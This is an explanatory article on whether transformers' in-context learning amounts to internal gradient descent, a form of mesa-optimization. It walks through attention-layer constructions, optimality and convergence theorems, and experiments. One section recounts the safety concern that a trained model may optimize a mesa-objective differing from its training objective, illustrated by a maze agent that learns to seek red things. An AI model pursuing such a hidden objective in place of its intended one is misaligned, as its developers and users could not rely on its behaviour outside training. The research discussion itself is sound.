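# Does next-token prediction turn transformers into mesa-optimizers? What the constructions, theorems and experiments show

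## What does it mean to call a trained transformer a mesa-optimizer?

A transformer is a neural network that makes predictions from an input sequence. Most large language models are transformers trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself runs an optimization process, which arose during training rather than being programmed in. The term comes from AI safety researchers, who worried that such a process might optimize for a different objective than the one used in training. Since 2022, several groups have applied the term to transformers on narrower grounds. They argue that when a transformer uses examples in its input to improve its predictions, it does so by something close to gradient descent, the family of methods engineers use to train it.

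### Next-token prediction and in-context learning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability.

Most theoretical work on the question replaces words with vectors of real numbers, which allows a simpler measure of error. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, use the squared distance between each element of a sequence and the prediction for it:

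$$\text{loss}(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\hat e_2-e_2\|^2+\|\hat e_3-e_3\|^2+\dots+\|\hat e_T-e_T\|^2\Big]$$

Here $e_t$ is the element at step $t$ of a sequence of length $T$, and $\hat e_t$ is the transformer's prediction of it from the elements before it. The predictions depend on all the transformer's weights, written $\theta$, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over the training sequences. This kind of training, which scores a prediction at every step, is called autoregressive training.

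A trained language model can pick up a task from its input. Given the prompt "sea: mer, bread: pain, house:", a good model continues with "maison", although nothing in the prompt mentions French or translation. In-context learning means improving predictions from examples in the input without changing the weights. It surprised researchers because next-token training does not explicitly aim at it. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) points out that natural text does not consist of worked examples of the tasks that people later put in prompts.

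Researchers who want a cleaner object of study often train for the ability directly, using few-shot regression training. They draw a random linear function, fill a prompt with input-label pairs from it, append one more input (the query), and score the network only on its prediction of the query's label. Every prompt uses a new function, so the network cannot succeed by memorizing one. Language models are trained on different data and scored differently, and Shen and colleagues object to using the name "in-context learning" for what both kinds of training produce.

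### What an attention layer computes

A transformer has a separate vector for each position in the sequence. Each layer computes an update and adds it to each vector, so information written by an early layer remains available to later ones. The running total is called the residual stream. The layers alternate between self-attention, which moves information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons, which transform each position separately.

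A self-attention layer multiplies the vector $e_j$ at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_j=W_Qe_j$, a key $k_j=W_Ke_j$ and a value $v_j=W_Ve_j$. The dot product of position $i$'s key with position $j$'s query measures how well the two match. The layer then adds to position $j$ a weighted sum of the values, passed through one more learned matrix $P$:

$$e_j\leftarrow e_j+P\sum_i a_{ij}v_i,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(k_i\cdot q_j)}{\sum_l\exp(k_l\cdot q_j)}$$

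The fraction on the right is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Practical models also divide the scores by the square root of the key's dimension, run several such computations ("heads") side by side and sum the results. In language models, the sum over positions includes only position $j$ and those before it, so that a prediction can't use the text it is supposed to predict.

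Looking up a word in a dictionary is one of the simplest tasks for such a layer, and *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) studies it. If each position holds an entry, with the headword in its key and the translation in its value, then a query built from the target word matches one key best, so that entry gets the most weight and its translation dominates the sum.

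Much of the theory concerns linear self-attention, which drops the softmax and uses the plain dot product as the weight, $a_{ij}=k_i\cdot q_j$. Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights. Linear weights can exceed one and can be negative, so the layer can subtract as well as average. The output is also a sum of products, without exponentials or division, which makes proofs about this version feasible. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, describe dropping the softmax as their only departure from the standard attention layer. Language models still usually use the softmax, however, so a theorem about linear attention needs a further argument before it applies to them.

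### Gradient descent on a squared error

Suppose the task is to fit a line through the origin, $y=wx$, to $n$ examples. The usual loss is half the mean squared error, and gradient descent lowers it by moving $w$ a little way against the slope of the loss:

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n(wx_i-y_i)^2,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n(wx_i-y_i)x_i$$

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. Take two examples with inputs 1 and 2 and labels 3 and 6, so the true slope is 3. Starting from $w=0$, the average of $x_iy_i$ is 7.5, and a step with $\eta=0.1$ moves $w$ to 0.75. The loss drops from 11.25 to about 6.3. Further steps bring $w$ closer to 3.

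Least squares computes the minimum of the loss in one step as $\sum x_iy_i/\sum x_i^2$, which here is 15/5, or 3. The two methods minimize the same loss but need different operations, because least squares divides by a quantity that changes with the examples.

With vectors in place of single numbers, the first gradient step from zero has a convenient form. The prediction it yields for a query $x_\star$ is

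$$\hat y_\star=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_\star\cdot x_i)$$

Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets this as a similarity-weighted sum of the labels in the context. An attention layer also sums values weighted by dot products, and this line of research begins with that resemblance.

### Optimizers found by optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the word "mesa-optimization", with "mesa" meant as the opposite of "meta". The paper defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans, policies or similar elements for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent on a network's weights qualifies because it searches through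 possible weights by their loss, and so does a chess program that compares lines of play. A bottle cap doesn't qualify because it runs no search itself, although a person searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle. The paper treats ordinary image classifiers the same way, since they are optimized by training but are generally not optimizers themselves.

Training can in principle produce a network that itself runs an optimization process. There are then two optimizers. The base optimizer is the training process that sets the model's weights, here gradient descent on a loss, and its criterion is the base objective. The mesa-optimizer is the trained model, and the mesa-objective is the objective it optimizes. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network when the algorithm it implements is an optimization algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing a small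 agent inside the network.

The distinction matters for safety because programmers specify only the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Training could give it the mesa-objective of reaching red things, and nobody would notice until it met a maze with blue doors and some other red object. They expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They thought inducing it in a 2019 system would probably require an artificial setup, and that the result would be hard to judge because "optimizer" has no precise general definition. The transformer experiments that followed did use artificial setups, and their results are hard to judge for that reason.

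In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues adopt the vocabulary and give it a more specific content. Their hypothesis is that the network, as it processes a sequence, fits a small linear model to that sequence. Write $\Phi$ for the parameters of this inner model, and $s_1,s_2,\dots$ for the observations. The pairs $(s_1,s_2)$, $(s_2,s_3)$ and so on serve as a training set, and the inner loss after $t$ observations is

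$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\frac12\|s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\|^2$$

For the sequence 1, 2, 4, the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the loss is zero at $\Phi=2$, and the predicted next element is 8. The network lowers $L_t$ using its gradient, then applies the fitted $\Phi$ to the latest observation. It does both in one forward pass, a single run of computation from input to output. $\Phi$ exists only in the network's activations, the temporary numbers it computes during that pass, and is fitted anew for each sequence. The base objective is the prediction error averaged over all training sequences, and the mesa-objective is the prediction error on the part of the current sequence that has already appeared.

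This usage is looser in at least one respect than the 2019 definition, which requires search guided by an explicitly represented objective. A network's weights can encode the formula for a gradient step on one particular loss, so the network can take that step without storing the loss or using it to compare candidates. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as the kind of search the definition requires.

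Von Oswald and colleagues gave the best-known statement of the idea in Hypothesis 1 of their earlier regression paper. They hypothesized that when transformers train on autoregressive tasks, in-context learning in the forward pass "is implemented by gradient-based optimization of an implicit auto-regressive inner loss", which the network constructs from the data in its context. They expected their findings on simplified transformers "to only explain a limited part of a complex process", and said that gradient descent may be one of many methods behind in-context learning. The hypothesis also goes beyond the paper's main experiments, which scored the network only on the last label, a difference from ordinary autoregressive training that they note.

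### Four claims under one slogan

"Transformers learn in context by gradient descent" can mean at least four things, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some setting of the weights makes the network perform gradient descent on its context. | A construction, that is, weights written down by hand, with a check that they reproduce the gradient step. |
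| Optimality | The weights with the lowest training loss perform gradient descent on the context. | A proof that no weights implementing anything else reach an equally low loss. |
| Convergence | Training from a stated starting point reaches those weights. | A proof that follows the weights through training, or repeated runs that end at them. |
| Language-model | Models trained on natural text use this procedure when they learn in context. | Measurements inside such models, with interventions showing that predictions depend on the procedure. |

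A transformer can have weights that implement gradient descent without those weights being optimal. Suppose a network for the line-fitting task is large enough to compute either one gradient step or the least-squares ratio. The step size is part of the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. With $\eta=0.4$, the step gives the correct slope for the inputs 1 and 2, since 0.4 times 7.5 is 3. For the inputs 1 and −1, with labels 3 and −3, it gives a slope of 1.2. Least squares gives 3 both times, so the weights for the gradient step are not the network's best. In a smaller network that cannot divide, the gradient step might be the best available. An optimality result therefore holds only for a particular architecture and a particular distribution of prompts.

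Training can fail to reach optimal weights even when they exist. For example, a model with two weights $a$ and $b$ and the loss $\frac12(ab-1)^2$ is optimal whenever $ab=1$. The derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ are $(ab-1)b$ and $(ab-1)a$. Both are zero when $a=b=0$, so training that starts there never moves. Linear attention has the same structure, because its output depends on one product of matrices ($PW_V$) multiplied by another ($W_K^\top W_Q$). This is one reason convergence theorems have to specify where training starts.

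Parity, the task of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, is a practical example. Hampe and colleagues recount that earlier work proved a transformer can compute it, but successful training has so far needed carefully staged curricula. A network that computes parity makes no mistakes, so no other weights could do better, yet ordinary training tends to miss them. Hubinger and colleagues had described this general obstacle as a problem of reachability. Gradient descent moves by small local improvements, so it may never find a good algorithm whose parts bring no benefit until most of them are in place. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) raises the same doubt, since a transformer needs specific weights to implement an algorithm and it is unclear whether training on random problems finds them. Some later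 papers use separate theorems to show which weights are best and whether training reaches them. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025), for example, first characterizes the best weights and then proves convergence.

A proof that training leads to a particular algorithm on one kind of data doesn't show that it will on another. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that must tell which points of a graph are connected. It proves that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can solve the problem exactly for graphs of diameter up to $3^L$, where the diameter is the longest of the shortest paths between connected points. Training finds the exact algorithm if most of the training graphs are within that limit. If most are beyond it, the same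 architecture learns a crude rule based on how many links each point has. So even if training on regression prompts provably leads a transformer to gradient descent, training on natural text might lead the same transformer to a different algorithm.

Shen and colleagues draw much the same distinction between the existence claim and the claim about language models. Their first hypothesis is that suitable transformer weights exist for a given task, while their second is about "any Transformer weights resulting from self-supervised pretraining" and any well-defined task. They are right that support for the first is weak support for the second. But the second is so strong that a single pretrained model failing to match gradient descent on a single task would refute it, even though some language models might still use gradient descent some of the time.

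The four claims also do not form a sequence in which each implies the one before it. All of them require that weights that perform gradient descent exist, but training can settle on such weights even if they are not the best ones, and a language model could use the procedure whatever happens in regression experiments. The convergence question is far from settled in general. In July 2026, Zhao still listed as open the question of which training dynamics produce circuits that resemble gradient descent.

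### Same outputs, different computation

Two networks are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same output for every input in some range. They are mechanistically equivalent if they also reach that output through the same intermediate steps. The 2019 definition depends on the mechanism. Hubinger and colleagues write that whether something is an optimizer is "a property of its internal structure", and Evan Hubinger repeated in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast that they had defined optimization "in a very mechanistic way".

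The formula for the first gradient step shows why behaviour alone may not reveal whether a program fits a model. One program could add up the products $y_ix_i$, store the result as a fitted weight vector, and multiply that vector by the query. Another could compare the query with each example and add up the labels, weighted by similarity. The two programs give the same output on every prompt, but only the first fits a model.

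*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives an exact example from consciousness research. A recurrent network of four noisy units and a simple feed-forward chain have identical input-output statistics at a given delay. But the recurrent network scores 0.28 bits on a measure of how integrated its internal workings are, while the chain scores zero. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish the two, no matter how many trials are run. Recording from one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

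Behavioural tests are still useful, mostly for ruling out algorithms. If a model's outputs differ from those of a proposed algorithm, the model is not running that algorithm, at least with the step size and starting point that the test assumed. If the outputs agree, several algorithms could still explain them. Shen and colleagues define "algorithmic equivalence" purely by equal outputs, which suits their search for mismatches but could not by itself confirm a mechanism. In their regression experiments, von Oswald and colleagues find that a trained layer's predictions closely match those of gradient descent. They note that the underlying algorithms could still differ, and then compare the trained weights with the hand-built ones.

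Access to a network's internals narrows the possible accounts of what it computes, but does not always leave only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports on a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute the exclusive-or of its inputs perfectly. Many different subnetworks each reproduced the full behaviour, and any given subnetwork had several valid interpretations. A transformer that appears to perform gradient descent under one interpretation of its activations may also have another, so the case for the mechanism has to include tests for which the competing interpretations predict different results.

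## How can an attention layer perform gradient descent, and what does the construction prove?

In their regression paper, von Oswald and colleagues prove the existence claim with a simple construction in which a single head of linear self-attention outputs the prediction that a linear model would make after one step of gradient descent.

### Matching the gradient step to the layer

Let the inner model be $y=Wx$ with initial weights $W_0$, and let the context contain $N$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$. With half the mean squared error as the loss, one gradient step changes the weights by

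$$\Delta W=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (y_i-W_0x_i)\,x_i^\top$$

The bracket is the model's error on example $i$. To make a prediction the network does not need $\Delta W$ itself, only its effect on some input $x_j$. Multiplying both sides by $x_j$ gives

$$\Delta W x_j=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (y_i-W_0x_i)\,(x_i\cdot x_j)$$

So the prediction at $x_j$ changes by the sum of the examples' errors, each weighted by the dot product of that example's input with $x_j$. A linear attention layer adds $P\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q_j)$ to position $j$, which has the same form. If each position holds an input and its label stacked in one vector, $e_j=(x_j,y_j)$, the two expressions match factor by factor.

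| Factor in the gradient step | Part of the layer | Matrix that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| $x_j$ | query $q_j$ | $W_Q$ keeps the input and sets the label to zero |
| $x_i$ | key $k_i$ | $W_K$ does the same |
| $W_0x_i-y_i$, the error with its sign reversed | value $v_i$ | $W_V$ applies $W_0$ to the input and subtracts the label |
| $\eta/N$ | projection | $P$ is the identity matrix times $\eta/N$ |

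Because of the reversed sign, the layer leaves $x_j$ unchanged and turns $y_j$ into $y_j-\Delta Wx_j$. The inner model's weights stay at $W_0$, but the errors change as if a gradient step had changed the weights to $W_0+\Delta W$, since $(W_0+\Delta W)x_j-y_j$ equals $W_0x_j-(y_j-\Delta Wx_j)$. The query has no label, so its label slot starts at $-W_0x_\star$. The layer turns this into $-(W_0+\Delta W)x_\star$, and changing the sign gives the prediction.

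Other matrices also work. The output depends only on the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$, and multiplying one product by a number while dividing the other by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore correct for scale before comparing trained weights with the construction.

The idea that linear attention involves a kind of learning predates the 2022 construction by von Oswald and colleagues, as they acknowledge. The sum $\sum_i v_i(k_i\cdot q)$ equals $(\sum_i v_ik_i^\top)\,q$, so the layer acts like a linear network whose weight matrix comes from the context. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such "fast weights" in 1992. In 2021, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber showed that they are equivalent to linear self-attention and designed a variant with an error-correcting rule. The 2022 construction shows that a linear attention layer can perform a gradient step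 without that rule, provided that each position pairs an input with its label.

A single step from $W_0 = 0$ can be described either as gradient descent or as storing associations in fast weights. When $W_0$ is zero, the error on each example is its label, so the step produces the matrix $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_ix_i^\top$. An associative memory that stores each label under its input builds the same matrix. Error correction first appears in the second step.

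### A worked example

Suppose the context has inputs 1 and 2 with labels 2 and 4, and the query is 3. The slope is 2 and the correct answer is 6. Let the initial weight be 0 and the step size 0.4. The average of $x_iy_i$ is 5, so gradient descent moves the weight to $0.4\times5=2$ and predicts 6. In the attention layer, the dot products of the query with the two keys are 3 and 6, and the output (after the change of sign) is

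$$\frac{0.4}{2}\,(2\cdot3+4\cdot6)=6$$

The same layer also changes the two examples' label slots from 2 and 4 to 0 and 0, because the fitted line passes through both points and leaves no error.

If we keep all the weights but change the context to inputs 1 and 1 with labels 2 and 2, the slope is still 2 and the correct answer is still 6, but the layer returns $0.2\,(2\cdot3+2\cdot3)=2.4$. The layer still reproduces gradient descent exactly, since a gradient step of this size also predicts 2.4. The prediction is wrong because the step size doesn't suit these inputs, as in the earlier line-fitting example. Starting from zero, one step reaches a fraction $\eta m$ of the true slope, where $m$ is the mean of the squared inputs. In the first context $m$ is 2.5 and the fraction is exactly 1, while in the second it is 0.4. With inputs 3 and 3 the fraction would be 3.6 and the prediction 21.6. A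 fixed step size therefore works only for contexts whose inputs have about the right scale. Von Oswald and colleagues observe the same weakness in plain gradient descent, where the loss rises steeply if they tune the step size for inputs between −1 and 1 and then widen the range.

Extra layers can make up for steps that are too short. *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023) proves by induction that, when all examples can attend to one another and $W_0$ is zero, the label slot of each example contains $y_j-w^{(l)}x_j$ after $l$ layers, where $w^{(l)}$ is the weight vector after $l$ gradient steps. Each slot contains the current error, so the next layer's values are the errors used in the next gradient step. In the context with inputs 1 and 1, the error on each example falls from 2 to 1.2 after one layer and to 0.72 after two. The prediction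 for the query is 2.4 after one layer, 3.84 after two, about 4.7 after three and about 5.96 after ten. With inputs 3 and 3, each layer multiplies the error by −2.6, so adding layers makes the error larger.

Stacking also requires that the query not attend to itself. In the first layer this makes no difference if $W_0$ is zero, because the query's label slot is empty. From the second layer on, the slot contains a partial prediction, which the layer would treat as the error on another example. Ding and colleagues point out that the original paper did not consider this.

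Von Oswald and colleagues extend the construction to nonlinear regression by putting a multilayer perceptron before the attention layer. The perceptron turns each $x_i$ into features $m(x_i)$, and the attention layer can then take the same gradient step on a linear model of those features rather than of the raw inputs.

### Predicting every next element

Autoregressive training requires a prediction at every position and not only at the end. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues adapt the construction to this case, with the inner model $\Phi$ and the mesa-objective $L_t$ described earlier. Their Proposition 1 assumes that each token has three parts:

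$$e_t=[\,\Phi_0s_t,\;s_t,\;s_{t-1}\,]$$

The first part is the initial prediction of the next observation, and the other two are the current and previous observations. The key at position $t'$ is the previous observation $s_{t'-1}$, the value is $\eta$ times the error $s_{t'}-\Phi_0s_{t'-1}$, and the query at position $t$ is $s_t$. Attention adds its output to the first part, which becomes

$$\Phi_0s_t+\eta\sum_{t'\le t}(s_{t'}-\Phi_0s_{t'-1})\,(s_{t'-1}\cdot s_t)=\big(\Phi_0-\eta\nabla L_t(\Phi_0)\big)\,s_t$$

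Because the causal mask hides later positions, position $t$ sums over exactly the pairs that make up $L_t$. A single layer therefore takes a gradient step on a different loss at every position, in parallel.

For the earlier sequence 1, 2, 4, with $\Phi_0=0$ and $\eta=0.2$, the layer predicts $0.2\,(2\cdot1+4\cdot2)\cdot4=8$ at the third position, which is correct. At the second position it predicts $0.2\,(2\cdot1)\cdot2=0.8$, but the correct value is 4. $L_t$ is a sum rather than an average, so its gradient tends to grow with each new pair, but the layer has to use the same $\eta$ at every position.

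More layers would be the obvious remedy, but under a causal mask, stacking this layer no longer gives gradient descent. Ding and colleagues show why for regression prompts. With full attention, the errors at all positions refer to one shared weight vector. Under the mask, position $i$ has seen only the first $i$ examples, so it has its own weights $w_i$, and later positions receive errors computed with those weights:

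$$w_j^{(l)}=w_j^{(l-1)}+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i\le j}\big(y_i-w_i^{(l-1)}x_i\big)\,x_i^\top$$

A true gradient step for position $j$ would have $w_j$ inside the bracket. Suppose both inputs are 1 and the labels are noisy, 2 and 4. Least squares gives the average, a slope of 3, and a deep stack with full attention converges to it. Under the mask, the first position fits its own example with a slope of 2. Its error is then zero, so it no longer contributes to the second position's update, and the second position converges to a slope of 4, which fits only its own example. If every input is 1, the last position still converges to the last label, rather than the average, no matter how many examples are added.

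Ding and colleagues prove that in general the stack converges to the weights of online gradient descent, which processes the examples one at a time with a step size that never shrinks. These weights may not approach the best fit, even with unlimited examples. Von Oswald and colleagues accordingly call the stacked version of Proposition 1 biased, and expect it to be slower than ordinary gradient descent with the same number of steps.

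Their Proposition 2 avoids the problem by computing something else in the intermediate layers. The least-squares prediction, with a penalty on large weights, is

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\Big(\sum_{t'<t}s_{t'+1}s_{t'}^\top\Big)\,H_t^{-1}s_t,\qquad H_t=\sum_{t'<t}s_{t'}s_{t'}^\top+\tfrac1\lambda I$$

The first factor is what a gradient step from zero already provides. If earlier layers could replace the query $s_t$ with $H_t^{-1}s_t$, one final gradient step would give the least-squares prediction. Linear attention cannot invert a matrix directly, but it can approximate the result by repeating

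$$z\leftarrow z+\alpha\,(s_t-H_tz)$$

This iteration stops changing $z$ only when $H_tz=s_t$, and it converges if $\alpha$ is small enough. The only difficult part is computing the sum of $s_{t'}(s_{t'}\cdot z)$ over past observations. A linear attention layer computes this sum when it uses the past observations as both keys and values and $z$ as the query.

For the sequence 1, 2, 4 without the penalty, $H_t$ at the third position is $1+4=5$, so $z$ should reach 0.8. Starting from zero with $\alpha=0.1$, it goes through 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. A final step with $\eta=1$ multiplies $z$ by 10, so the predictions are 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, approaching 8. At the second position the same weights give 0.4, 0.76 and 1.08, approaching 4 more slowly. There is no bias because every layer uses the original observations as keys and values, so the half-finished results of other positions never enter the sum.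 Von Oswald and colleagues also describe a faster version, the Chebyshev iteration, which uses the last two approximations in each step. The result is exact only in the limit of many layers.

In this procedure, every layer before the last rescales the query, without updating $\Phi$ or measuring any prediction error. Only the last layer takes a gradient step on the mesa-objective, so the procedure can't be described as one gradient step on the inner model per layer. The paper still calls it a mesa-optimizer because its final output minimizes the mesa-objective, which is a reasonable use of the word.

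### A construction from general-purpose operations

In parallel work, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved the existence claim for a network much closer to a standard language model in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* The network has softmax attention, multilayer perceptrons and a causal mask, and its inputs and labels occupy separate positions. The paper shows that one layer can perform any of four basic operations: copying numbers to a later position, multiplying two stored matrices, dividing by a stored number, and forming a linear combination. Multiplication relies on the curvature of GELU, the smooth nonlinear function in the perceptrons. For small $a$ and $b$, $\text{GELU}(a+b)-\text{GELU}(a)-\text{GELU}(b)$ is close to a constant times $ab$.

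The network can then perform a gradient step as a short sequence of operations. It copies an input to the position of its label, computes the current prediction, subtracts the label, multiplies by the input, and updates a weight vector. It then copies the new vector to the query's position and multiplies it by the query. The proof uses nine operations, one per layer, for a step on a single example, and a pass through $n$ examples needs a number of layers proportional to $n$. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction handles all $n$ examples in one layer but never stores the fitted weights. Akyürek and colleagues' network fits a model more literally because it stores them.

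Their second theorem uses the same operations for a method that involves no gradient. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse of a matrix after one more example:

$$(A+xx^\top)^{-1}=A^{-1}-\frac{A^{-1}xx^\top A^{-1}}{1+x^\top A^{-1}x}$$

Applied once per example, it produces the exact ridge regression solution, with no step size to tune. But it needs more memory because the network has to store a whole matrix, so the size of its vectors grows with the square of the input dimension rather than linearly, as in the gradient step.

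### What the one-layer construction assumes

The one-layer construction needs attention without the softmax, because a softmax layer can only output a weighted average of the labels. In the worked example, with $P$ set to the identity, softmax would turn the scores 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the layer would predict about 3.9. For the query −3, it would predict about 2.1, but the correct answer is −6.

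The difference shrinks under some conditions. Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, prove that as the context grows, the output of a softmax head comes to point in the same direction as one gradient step from zero. The step is on the expected loss over the whole data distribution, not the loss over the particular examples. The step size is positive and can depend on the query. The proof requires inputs whose statistics stay the same along the sequence and whose distribution is elliptical, meaning a stretched version of one that looks the same in every direction (for example, a Gaussian centred on zero). Text is unlikely to meet these conditions closely.

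The construction also assumes that each input already shares a position with its label, whereas ordinary prompts put the two in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues show in their regression paper that one extra attention layer, linear or softmax, can pair them if each token also carries a code for its position. At each position, the layer uses the code to locate the next token and copy the label from it. A causal mask would block access to the next token, which is why the three-part token of the autoregressive version uses the previous observation instead. Pairing neighbours suits a sequence where each element depends on the one before, but in a regression prompt it would also pair each label with the unrelated input that follows it.

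Finally, the step size depends on the length of the context. The weights contain the fixed number $\eta/N$, so the layer takes a step of size $\eta$ only when there are $N$ examples. If we repeat both examples of the first worked context, the inputs become 1, 2, 1, 2 and the labels 2, 4, 2, 4. The average loss hasn't changed, so gradient descent still predicts 6, but the layer adds up twice as many terms and returns 12. A softmax layer wouldn't have this problem, because repeating the whole context leaves its averages unchanged.

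Akyürek and colleagues' construction needs neither linear attention nor paired tokens, so the claim that some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent does not depend on these simplifications. They matter for the stronger claim that a single layer performs one step of it.

### Why existence does not single out gradient descent

A construction proves only that a transformer can implement an algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues note that their own results bound what it takes to "implement (though not necessarily learn) each algorithm".

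A construction does put an upper bound on the lowest training loss an architecture can reach, because the best weights must do at least as well as the constructed ones. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines constructions with a bound on how much training data is needed, and proves that a transformer with the lowest loss on enough regression prompts predicts nearly as well as the best linear model for each new prompt. The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss. It also concerns only the accuracy of the predictions, so the transformer could be using any algorithm that is accurate enough.

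There are many such algorithms. Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, can also be built from Akyürek and colleagues' operations. For a squared loss it requires inverting the same matrix $H$ as before, which can be done by repeating $Z\leftarrow Z(2I-HZ)$. Each repetition takes two matrix multiplications and a subtraction. In the single-number case with $H=5$ and a start at 0.1, the first three steps give 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.199, approaching 0.2, while the iteration behind Proposition 2 gives 0.15, 0.175 and 0.1875. Spectral methods, which work with the directions in which the inputs vary most, can be built too. The simplest way to find the leading direction is to multiply a vector by $H$ repeatedly and rescale it each time, which needs only multiplication and division.

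Bai and colleagues construct transformer weights for several other standard statistical methods, including ridge regression, logistic regression for yes-or-no labels, and the Lasso, which favours models with few nonzero coefficients. They also approximate gradient descent on a small two-layer neural network. Their transformers take paired tokens and replace the softmax with a ReLU, a function that sets negative scores to zero. For ridge regression, three heads per layer are enough, and the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision. The transformer needs more layers when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

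Most of these constructions run gradient descent, or a close variant, internally, so they are weaker evidence for rivals to gradient descent than the list suggests. They mainly show that the inner loss can vary. The paper's results on choosing among algorithms go further. In one construction, the transformer splits the examples in its context into two groups, fits several models to the first group, and predicts with those that do best on the second. In another, a single attention layer with six heads checks whether every label is 0 or 1. Later layers apply logistic regression if so, and least squares if the labels are spread over other values. A network like this has no single in-context algorithm, since the procedure depends on the prompt.

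The existence of a construction for gradient descent does not show that transformers use it, because constructions also exist for Sherman–Morrison updates, Newton's method and selection among several methods, and a network cannot run all of them on the same prompt. The constructions do differ in how much computation they need. One layer of linear attention cannot perform nine operations in sequence, so the simple gradient step has an advantage in very small networks. Most language models have dozens of layers and very wide vectors, which is enough to implement any of these methods, at least on small problems.

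The one-layer construction is more valuable as a hypothesis to test, because it specifies, up to scale, which matrices researchers should find in a trained layer. Vaguer resemblances to gradient descent are less informative. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) found that untrained models, which do not learn in context at all, score about as well as trained ones on similarity measures used to link language models to gradient descent.

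## Does training on regression examples lead one attention layer to gradient descent?

The construction by von Oswald and colleagues doesn't show whether training would produce similar weights. In 2023, three groups proved theorems on this question for a single layer of linear self-attention trained on few-shot regression. Each prompt contains $n$ examples, the inputs are Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions, and in the basic case the labels are exactly $y_i=w\cdot x_i$. The loss is averaged over all possible prompts.

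### The weights with the lowest loss

The best weights depend on how much the inputs vary in each direction, which their covariance matrix $\Lambda$ describes. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues prove that when the components of $w$ are independent standard Gaussians, this prediction has the lowest loss the layer can reach:

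$$\hat y_\star=x_\star^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i\Big),\qquad \Gamma=\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)\Lambda+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{n}I$$

The bracket on the left is the direction of the first gradient step from zero, and $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the total variance of the inputs. Multiplying the step by $\Gamma^{-1}$ makes this preconditioned gradient descent, in which a fixed matrix rescales the step by different amounts in different directions. If the inputs are isotropic, with variance 1 in every direction, then $\Gamma$ is a multiple of the identity and the layer takes a plain gradient step of size $n/(n+d+1)$.

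Preconditioning helps because a plain gradient step puts more emphasis on the directions in which the inputs vary most. Suppose there are two directions, with variances 4 and 1, and the true weights are both 1. With many examples, the average of $y_ix_i$ approaches (4, 1), and no single step size turns that into (1, 1). The best layer for prompts of ten examples divides the two components by 4.9 and 1.6, so its estimates average about 0.82 and 0.63. With the best layer for prompts of 1,000 examples, both averages are above 0.99. The term $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)/n$ acts much like the penalty in ridge regression, shrinking the estimates when examples are few, especially in the directions with little variance.

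Like the step size, the preconditioner is fixed in the layer's weights. It reflects the covariance of the training distribution, whereas least squares uses the covariance of the examples in the prompt.

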